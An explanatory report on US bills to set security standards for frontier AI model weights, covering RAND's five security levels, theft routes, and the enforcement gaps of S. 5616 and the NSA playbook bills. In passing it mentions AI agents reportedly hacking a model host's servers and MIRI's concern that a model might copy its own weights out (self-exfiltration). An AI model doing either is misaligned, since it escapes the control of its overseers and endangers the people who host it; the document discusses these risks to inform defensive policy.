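# Bills in the US Congress to set security standards for frontier AI model weights

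## Model weights, the risk of theft and how Congress can set a security standard

Since 2024, members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to prevent the theft of the weights of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Some proposals would set binding cybersecurity standards for the companies that train such models. Others would have an intelligence agency write advice, or would make the companies publish security plans and report thefts. Congress has enacted one provision, section 6601 of the defense policy act of December 2025, which calls for advice from the National Security Agency. The proposals differ on which attackers a developer should be able to stop, what it has to protect, and what happens if it falls short.

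The bills concern "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each bill defines this group differently, but several treat a model as "frontier" once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A single model can have billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the output is good. After that, anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer.

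Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary in this field. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but needs computing power to run the model, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights.

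The file is also small relative to its value. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection carrying 1 gigabit a second can copy those 16 trillion bits in about 4.4 hours, while one carrying 1 megabit a second takes about 185 days. Some defenses therefore aim to slow the copying. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to stretch covert exfiltration, which means copying data out of the developer's systems without permission, from minutes and hours to days and years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output rates. Some thought the limits would be very useful with almost no downside, while others thought they would be ineffective and ruinous for legitimate customers.

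A developer can do little after its model weights are stolen. On its own servers, it can watch how people use the model, ban accounts and fix flaws for everybody at once, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no one can roll back existing copies of "open-weight" models, which developers release for anyone to download, and that users can remove the safeguards by further training. A stolen closed model would carry the same risks, and the thief would have none of a legitimate company's commercial or legal reasons for restraint.

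The value of stolen weights depends on how far closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. The same report estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open-weight models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If so, a thief who wants general capability would gain months. That has some value in a race between states, but it weakens the claim that one theft would decide the race. The case for strong protection is better when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can yet do.

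Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. This copies capabilities without copying the weights, so securing the stored file does not prevent it. RAND still includes distillation in its list of attacks because its report covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft.

### Attackers and routes

Criminals might steal weights to sell them or to run a model without its safeguards. Insiders (employees and contractors) already have access that an outsider would have to gain. Nation states have the most money and patience, and methods that no one else has. RAND cites a 2020 US defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, and an FBI director's statement implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

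RAND sorted 38 ways to get access to model weights into nine categories. Several are ordinary computer crimes, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords or finding a less guarded copy of the weights. Others involve going through a supplier, physically entering a building, or using people the attacker bribes, threatens or places in a job. Defending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. RAND judged eight of the 38 ways probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

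An incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how suppliers can expose a developer's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access remained possible for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took weights. A stolen key is a much less serious loss than stolen weights because the developer can revoke the key.

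More recent work adds the AI system itself to the list of attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked modeling how AI systems could attack the infrastructure that hosts them among the most cost-effective projects in the field. Attacks by AI systems are no longer only theoretical. CBS News mentions the OpenAI agents that hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that defines the thief as a foreign state might not cover such a case.

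### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the most capable attacker that a system at each level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
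| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept on servers only, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
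| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to succeed against top state operations. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

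The top security levels matter to anyone drafting a statute because they address the fear of Chinese or Russian theft. RAND warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but it built them on documents that could serve as one. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a federal publication on protecting sensitive information, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence.

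A bill that covers only model weights would leave out the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to cover them. Algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen technique can save a rival a great deal of computation. People can also pass on a technique in conversation, which makes it harder to guard than a 2-terabyte file of weights.

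### How well developers are protected

There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker added that no one states this publicly. If the guess is right, the typical developer could be confident of stopping an opportunistic hacker, but not much more.

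Companies' stated plans go somewhat further. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of the model's weights. (Anthropic's safety levels are separate from RAND's security levels.) *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that matches security levels to what a model can do. The policy recommends level 2 for a model that helps with chemical or biological weapons, on the grounds that the people who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be capable thieves. It recommends level 4 for a model that automates AI research, but only if the whole field adopts that level together.

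That last condition is probably the best argument for legislation in a company's own documents, because a developer that bears the burden of stronger security alone falls behind those that do not. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, interprets their policies to mean that they plan no more than SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI, and calls this very inadequate. It accepts that stronger security is not needed yet, but argues that a company cannot switch to SL5 on the day it needs it.

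The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two findings are compatible if leaks don't count as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is little reassurance, because according to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and most state operations never become public.

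Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between AI adoption and AI security is still widening, and that developers face threats from states that no single company can handle. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand the firm's market. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that companies may lack the resources to protect themselves alone and do not have the classified intelligence that governments have.

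Congress does not have the figures either. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to five developers at the end of September 2026. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for an account of their defenses.

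### Legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

Guidance is advice that an agency publishes and that no one is legally required to follow. Section 6601 falls into this category. Agencies already issue guidance. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms were distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

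A company commits to more when it adopts a voluntary standard, because outsiders can then compare its conduct with the text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI governance schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes one example, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies signed. A company may leave a voluntary standard at any time, but if it falsely claims to comply, the Federal Trade Commission may take action against it for deception.

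The government can also require security through its contracts, though the terms bind only developers that want its business. NIST SP 800-171 is advice for most companies, but defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information have to follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1513, which directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. A developer that fails to meet such terms can lose the contract, and one that lies about meeting them risks a fraud suit.

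A duty to publish or report applies whether or not a company sells to the government. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require developers to publish a safety framework, and both also cover the protection of weights. Reporting duties start after something has gone wrong, and RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count unauthorized exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident", the kind of event that such duties cover. A pure disclosure law penalizes companies for failing to disclose or for making false statements, so a company could comply by accurately describing a mediocre defense. Outside audits, which Illinois S.B. 315 requires, make it harder for a mediocre defense to go unnoticed.

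Only a binding standard makes weak security itself an offense. The statute, or an agency acting under it, specifies measures or an outcome, someone inspects, and a developer that falls short pays a fine or loses permission to operate. Senate bill S. 5616 of 2024 proposed standards of this kind. RAND discusses why they are difficult to draft. A company can comply with a flexible rule and still be insecure, while a detailed rule can lead a security team to follow a checklist instead of fixing its real weaknesses.

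Legal force and technical ambition are separate things. Guidance can describe SL5, and a binding rule can demand no more than SL2.

### The agencies and the path of a bill

Four agencies appear repeatedly in the bills. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center works on threats to AI systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises private companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards but does not enforce them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models under voluntary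 agreements. CSIS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as CAISI's partners.

A proposal often begins as a discussion draft, which a member or a committee circulates for comment. It has no number and no formal standing. Once a member introduces it, it becomes a bill with a number that starts with "H.R." in the House or "S." in the Senate, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Most bills stop there because the committee never votes on them. To become law, a bill has to pass both chambers in identical form, and then the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto.

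If a bill stalls in committee, its sponsors can attach the text to another bill that is expected to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members can add provisions in committee, on the floor or in the final negotiations between the chambers. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the fiscal 2026 act covers subjects as varied as secure phones for senior officials and a data program at embassies. Using the NDAA probably also affects what the provisions require, since nearly all the AI provisions in that summary direct the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and hardly any direct private developers.

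Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, however far it has advanced. To revive a bill, a member has to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and goes back to committee.

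## The 2024 Senate proposals for a federal oversight office with binding cybersecurity standards

Senate bill S. 5616 would have made weak security an offense for frontier AI developers. Five senators introduced it in December 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, which was too late for a vote. Four of them had published a framework with the same aim that April. In 2023, two other senators had proposed licenses for AI developers, and President Biden had ordered developers to report how they protected their model weights.

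### Licenses and reports in 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The five-paragraph outline, listed in the policy database AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, companies would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit license applicants.

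The outline's conditions did not include protecting model weights. Its closest provision was a call for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Such rules restrict a company that wants to sell or share a model, but do little against someone who copies it without permission. The oversight body could perhaps have treated security as part of risk management, but the outline did not require it to.

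CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that before the government can license AI companies, it has to define the harms it wants them to prevent. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. In June 2024, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that there were several proposals to supervise advanced AI and that Congress had not fast-tracked any of them.

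Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them (Federal Register, 2023). These were large general-purpose models that could seriously help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, or could evade human control. Each company had to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how the company protected its training process "against sophisticated threats". Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

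The order set no minimum level of security, but it was still useful because it would have given the government information about developers' security that the public did not have. Its wording on intent also required companies to start reporting before they had a model that could be stolen.

Presidents can revoke executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (The White House, 2025).

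### The framework of April 2024

On April 16, 2024, while the order was still in force, four senators (Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King) wrote to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. In their letter and framework (U.S. Senate, 2024), they called for permanent rules against four "extreme risks": the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They acknowledged other problems, such as fraud, bias and disinformation, but left them to other proposals.

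The framework would have regulated frontier models at three stages. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have to report big purchases and vet their customers. Developers would have to notify the government before a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and "adhere to cybersecurity standards to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen". They would also need a license to release a model, with tiers based on risk. A developer could publish a low-risk model for anyone to download but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

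The security requirement is only part of a sentence, but it makes clearer than the bill that followed that the standards would have covered unreleased models. It refers to models leaking "prematurely", which means before their developers release them. Unreleased models are probably the ones a rival state would most want.

The senators left open who would enforce all this, and gave four options:

- a new interagency body, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks
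- the Commerce Department, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
- a new agency.

The senators asked for comments on their framework by May 17, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed. One response came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers smarter-than-human AI a possible threat to human existence. MIRI (2024) welcomed the framework but wanted the security standards to guard against the models as well as human thieves, because a capable model might copy its own weights to a less secure location, which MIRI called self-exfiltration. Measures against theft would probably help at first, but MIRI warned that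 specialized defenses take a lot of time and money to build, so standards should require them well before anyone measures the danger.

MIRI also asked for external audits of both safety and security, because developers should not be "grading their own homework". It reminded the senators that a thief can cheaply strip a stolen model of its safeguards. This matters because S. 5616 would have had the government review such safeguards much more closely than the security of the weights.

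The working group's leaders did not take up the plan. Their May 2024 road map left AI legislation to the ordinary committees. Roll Call found that the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks just once.

### Which models and companies the bill covered

Romney, Reed, Moran and King introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, together with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) chose the second of the four options. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 also relies on a Commerce post. The 2024 bill added radiological weapons to the list of risks and replaced the license with a review that could end in a ban on release.

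The bill's duties depend on the term "covered frontier artificial intelligence model". A model has to meet three conditions:

1. Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
2. It is either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
3. It is "accessible to users in the United States".

The sponsors said this covered only models "still yet to be developed". The bill also required owners to report the location of any very large data center, defined as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A center running at that rate would reach the 10^26 threshold in just under 12 days.

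As MIRI had told the senators, a fixed threshold covers fewer models of a given capability over time because algorithms improve. If the computation needed for that capability keeps halving every eight months, it would fall to an eighth in two years, and a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations without being subject to the bill's requirements. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under S. 5616, the secretary of commerce would only recommend changes to Congress, at least every two years, and Congress would have to pass another law to make them. The bill also dropped the executive order's lower threshold for biology models. It would cover a model designed for biology only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the order's figure.

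The third condition is the most problematic for security. Read literally, it excludes a model that a company has finished training but not released, because outside users cannot access it. Such a model would be just as useful to a thief as a released one.

A court would probably reject the literal reading and include models that are still being developed for release. The bill provides for a review before release, which would make no sense if a model became "covered" only after release. Its definition of a developer also includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model, when there is not yet a model to use. Employees who use a model inside the company might also count as "users", which the bill does not define.

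The security duty also applies to companies, and the standards would protect "model weights" in general, not just the weights of covered models. Once a company had one covered model on the market, the standards could extend to all the model weights on its servers. This narrows the gap to companies that train a very capable model for their own use, never intend to sell access to it, and have no other covered model. Adding "or intended for internal use" to the third condition would have closed the gap.

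The definition of a developer is too broad because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. A small company that downloaded an open-weight model above the threshold and adapted it for legal work would have had the same security duties as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it.

### The security standard

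Section 7, which sets out the standard, is two sentences long. The first directs the head of CISA, in coordination with the NSA, NIST and the new office, to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards for covered developers to implement to safeguard "artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information". The second allows CISA to draw on best practices from agencies' joint bulletins.

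Section 8(c) makes the standards binding. A covered developer "shall implement" them and report to the under secretary on how it has done so. Section 5(a)(2) gives the office a year to set up procedures for these reports. The procedures "may also include" ways to check the reports' accuracy.

Three things are missing from section 7.

The bill does not name the attackers that models should be secured against. Its findings mention terrorists and hostile states, but as people who might misuse a model, and section 7 does not refer back to them. Supporters made their own assumptions. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the bill would secure models against cyberattacks "from foreign adversaries". Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation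 to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* refers more generally to cyber breaches and intellectual property theft. The playbook bills of 2025 name nation-states and other highly resourced actors as the attackers.

An advantage of not specifying the attacker is that CISA could have written standards against criminals, dishonest employees and the AI systems themselves, all of which a definition limited to foreign states would exclude. But CISA could also have written standards that protected only against criminals.

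Section 7 did not specify a level of protection, so "safeguard" could have meant anything from RAND's SL2 to its SL5. The option to "identify" standards made a modest result more likely, because adopting an existing document is much easier than writing a new one. NIST SP 800-171, which RAND places at SL3, would have been an obvious candidate. If CISA had adopted only that document, it would have complied with section 7, but developers would still have had no standard designed to stop the foreign intelligence services that worried the sponsors. The NSA might have pushed the standards higher, since it knows the most about how states break in, but it had no veto.

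A single clause would have been enough to state the security goal, for example "sufficient to resist theft by the most capable state actors". Security measures go out of date, and even RAND's experts disagreed about what the top levels require. These are good reasons not to list measures in a statute, but weaker reasons to leave out the goal.

The bill set no deadline for CISA to write the cybersecurity standards. It gave Commerce 180 days to set up the office, and the office had until a year after enactment to issue its rules on customer checks, its standards for testing models and its reporting procedures. Section 8(e) would have let the secretary of commerce set timelines, but only for the duties in section 8, which included implementing the standards but not writing them. The office might well have finished its procedures for reporting on the standards before CISA had written them. The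 bill also did not require CISA to update the standards after issuing them.

The provision on checking is almost as loose, since "may also include" leaves the office free to rely on whatever developers tell it. The senators did not require external security audits, which MIRI had recommended seven months earlier. They did require procedures to protect the sensitive information in the reports, as a detailed account of a developer's defenses would be very useful to a thief.

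Under the bill, developers would have reported that they were following the standards, but they would not have had to tell the government if someone stole their weights. CISA could perhaps have added that requirement to the standards.

The bill would also have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to identify their foreign customers and report suspicious ones. This might have made it harder for a criminal group to rent computing power in the United States to run a stolen model, but it would not have hindered a state with its own data centers.

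### Enforcement

Section 9 has three penalties or remedies, which press coverage tended not to distinguish. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers that did not comply would face criminal and civil penalties, but under the bill's text a developer could go to prison for only one violation.

| What the developer does | Fine of up to $1 million a day | Suit by the Attorney General | Prison |
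|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to implement the section 7 security standards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fails to report on its implementation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Releases a model without the required evaluation or notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowingly releases a model that the under secretary has prohibited | Yes | Yes | Up to 10 years |

The fine would apply to any breach of the act or its regulations, whether or not the developer knew it was in breach. The under secretary "shall" impose it, so it is compulsory, but there is no minimum, so the amount could be trivial. At the maximum rate, a year of non-compliance would cost $365 million, and 78 days would cost as much as training GPT-4, according to an estimate cited by RAND. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which would presumably include an order to fix the developer's security.

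Developers would owe these penalties for failing to follow the standards, whether or not anyone stole their weights. A developer that met the standards would owe nothing, even if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights. This is sensible, since most companies cannot be sure of stopping a top intelligence service, but it means that the law's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the standards.

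The bill's strongest power, to block a model's release, had little to do with theft. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", and submit the results. The office would then have 90 days for any review. It would compare what someone could do with the model's help to what the same person could do without it, and judge whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the chance of dangerous outputs. The under secretary could prohibit release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer could then ask for another review or appeal to the secretary.

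During a review, the under secretary also had to ensure that the developer was complying with the rest of the act, including the security standards. But weak security was not a ground for prohibiting release. The bill ties the review to what a model produces, so an under secretary would probably have failed if they had argued that an easily stolen model is itself a "cyber risk".

The bill's most serious flaw as a law against theft is that a developer would pay a fine for poor security, but the office would have no power to hold back the model until the developer fixed the problem. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but its training makes it refuse. The office could approve the model on the strength of those refusals, which would be little protection if someone stole the weights from a badly defended server.

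The bill also did not require developers to wait for a review to end before releasing a model. It banned the release of prohibited models, and a model under review was not yet prohibited. The office could perhaps have added this requirement through its regulations.

### Arguments for and against

In Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He pointed to the 90-day limit and to a presumption that models would be approved. The presumption appears in the sponsors' summary but not in the bill, which has a similar effect because a model is legal to release unless the under secretary prohibits it. His claim about cost is plausible for the review but harder to defend for security. SL4 and SL5 would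 require expensive changes to how a company works, and a standard that cost almost nothing would probably not stop a state attacker.

Roll Call quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research organization, as arguing that regulation will come too late if Congress waits for concrete harms, because AI advances faster than policy. The argument is especially strong for the theft of model weights, because no regulator can order a foreign government to return them as it could order a company to withdraw a harmful product.

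Other industries already work under binding security rules. RAND later examined seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they aim to improve security by enforcing common standards. Common standards for AI would also keep careful developers from falling behind less careful rivals.

The senators wrote in both the framework and the bill that new rules should not "bar new entrants". Their main protection for these companies was the threshold of 10^26 operations, which few companies could afford to cross in 2024. But much of the cost of good security is fixed. A supervised server room and a team that watches for intruders cost a start-up about as much as they cost a large company, so they are a far greater burden on the start-up. The clause on fine-tuning would have made this problem worse. Section 7 would have allowed CISA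 to write lighter standards for smaller companies, but would not have required it to.

IBM opposed licensing and federal oversight of advanced models. According to Roll Call, its vice president Chris Padilla argued in June 2024, before the bill existed, that many outside developers can find dangers in an open model better than one company can in its own product. He preferred to make developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause.

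S. 5616 partly met this objection. It dropped licenses and expressly treated the release of an open model as a lawful kind of deployment. But it also dropped the framework's tiers, so the office could only prohibit a release or allow it, with no formal option of limited access. Open models would also have been harder to get through review if the office had followed MIRI's advice to ignore safeguards that users can remove. The drafters seem to have forgotten open models when they wrote the security provisions. A developer that planned to publish its weights would still have had to implement standards for safeguarding them, and the text makes no exception for the period after release, when protecting them no longer makes sense.

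IBM's alternative works badly when weights are stolen, because the person who causes the harm would be a thief, perhaps an officer of a foreign government whom no American court can reach. The victims could sue the developer for careless security, but they would have to show that the weights came from that developer and that better security would have prevented the attack.

The bill addressed CSET's earlier point about defining harms by limiting the tests to five kinds of risk and requiring the office to measure them against a baseline. It did less to ensure that the office would have enough money and staff. It authorized $50 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Green-Lowe described a team of 50 technical experts. The bill allowed the office to hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies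 for staff but would not have guaranteed that it could find them. Eight agencies, including the NSA and CISA, would also have had to lend the office at least one employee each for a year or more.

The bill authorized the $50 million for the office and nothing for CISA, which would have had to write the security standards. CISA would also have had no deadline, and would have depended on another department to enforce the standards.

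Supporters could answer that an understaffed office would not have held up the industry. The office did not have to review every model, and the under secretary could prohibit a release only after a review. That should reassure companies, but it also means that an understaffed office would have let models through without review.

### How the bill lapsed

In June 2024, Romney told Roll Call that his plan was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. When he introduced the bill in December, he called it a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill tracker from the science policy news service FYI, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), records no action after the introduction. The bill died when the Congress ended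 on January 3, 2025. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day.

Seventeen days later, Trump revoked the executive order, which left the federal government without either its reporting duty on weight security or the bill that would have gone further. Green-Lowe had called the bill a blueprint for 2025, but the new administration moved away from mandatory review. A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order states that nothing in that part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

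## The 2025 bills for an AI security playbook written by the National Security Agency

Four members of the House introduced H.R. 3919 on June 11, 2025, five months after S. 5616 died. The bill would have the government advise AI developers on security instead of fining them for lacking it. It would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for preventing the theft of advanced AI. Two senators introduced a revised version, S. 3202, on November 19. A version of the proposal became law a month later as section 6601 of the defense authorization act.

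Both bills would impose duties only on the NSA. The agency would have to consult developers and write advice for them, but developers could refuse to be consulted and ignore the advice. AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) classes the Senate bill as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

### The sponsors and their reasons

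Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, chaired the House intelligence subcommittee responsible for the NSA, and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey was its senior Democrat. Their cosponsors, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, led the House Select Committee on China. The NSA was a natural choice for members with these jobs, but Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also called on the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to support industry efforts against Chinese theft, according to the select committee.

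Three of the four sponsors named China or its Communist Party as the threat in their joint announcement, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). In Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, LaHood said that China has a plan to replace the United States, that stealing data is part of it, and that America is ahead in AI "but not by much". A small lead makes it more likely that one theft would change who is ahead.

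The sponsors' main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. They wrote that there was evidence it had used "illegal distillation techniques" on American models, but they did not name the law it had broken. Distillation leaves the weights untouched, so the example does not show that anyone had broken into a developer's servers. LaHood and Gottheimer had already proposed in February to stop federal employees from downloading DeepSeek's app, according to Nextgov's *House bill would task NSA with developing AI security playbook* (2025). In April 2026, Moolenaar and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee opened an investigation into Chinese distillation and theft of intellectual property.

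The bill's supporters offered better evidence for it. In *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*, MacKenzie cited research by the firm Gladstone AI, which found that the top American labs were vulnerable to theft of their weights and that cheap sabotage could disable the labs for months. He added that independent experts thought the country was years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced state attackers. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill as a first step.

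The sponsors overstated what their bill would do. In their announcement, they promised to protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards", but the bill contains no standards and does not require anyone to implement any. LaHood told Fox News that the bill focused partly on restricting investment in China, but that is not in the text. He may have been thinking of his other proposals.

### Which AI, which thefts and which thieves

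The text of H.R. 3919, U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), rests on three definitions. S. 3202 repeats them with small changes.

"Covered AI technologies" are advanced AI systems with critical capabilities that the NSA's director judges "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen by threat actors". The bill's examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyber offense, autonomy, persuasion, research, and self-improvement. The definition covers systems built by companies, the government or partnerships of the two.

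This test avoids two problems with S. 5616, which sets a fixed computation threshold and covers only models that people in the United States can use. An unreleased model can therefore count. For the playbook, the NSA would also have to look at developers "capable of producing" covered technologies, so it could study a company before the company had built anything that qualified.

The disadvantage is that only the director would know for certain what is covered, because the bill does not require the director to publish a list or explain a decision. This would be a serious flaw in a law with fines, since a developer could not tell whether it was breaking the law, but it matters much less for advice. A future Congress that wanted to make the playbook binding would have to write a new definition as well as add a penalty.

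The bill defines "technology theft" as any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation, by any means, of covered technologies or their components. The components include model weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights", so the definition covers know-how as well as files. The means include cyberattacks, insiders, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use) and "exploitation of public interfaces".

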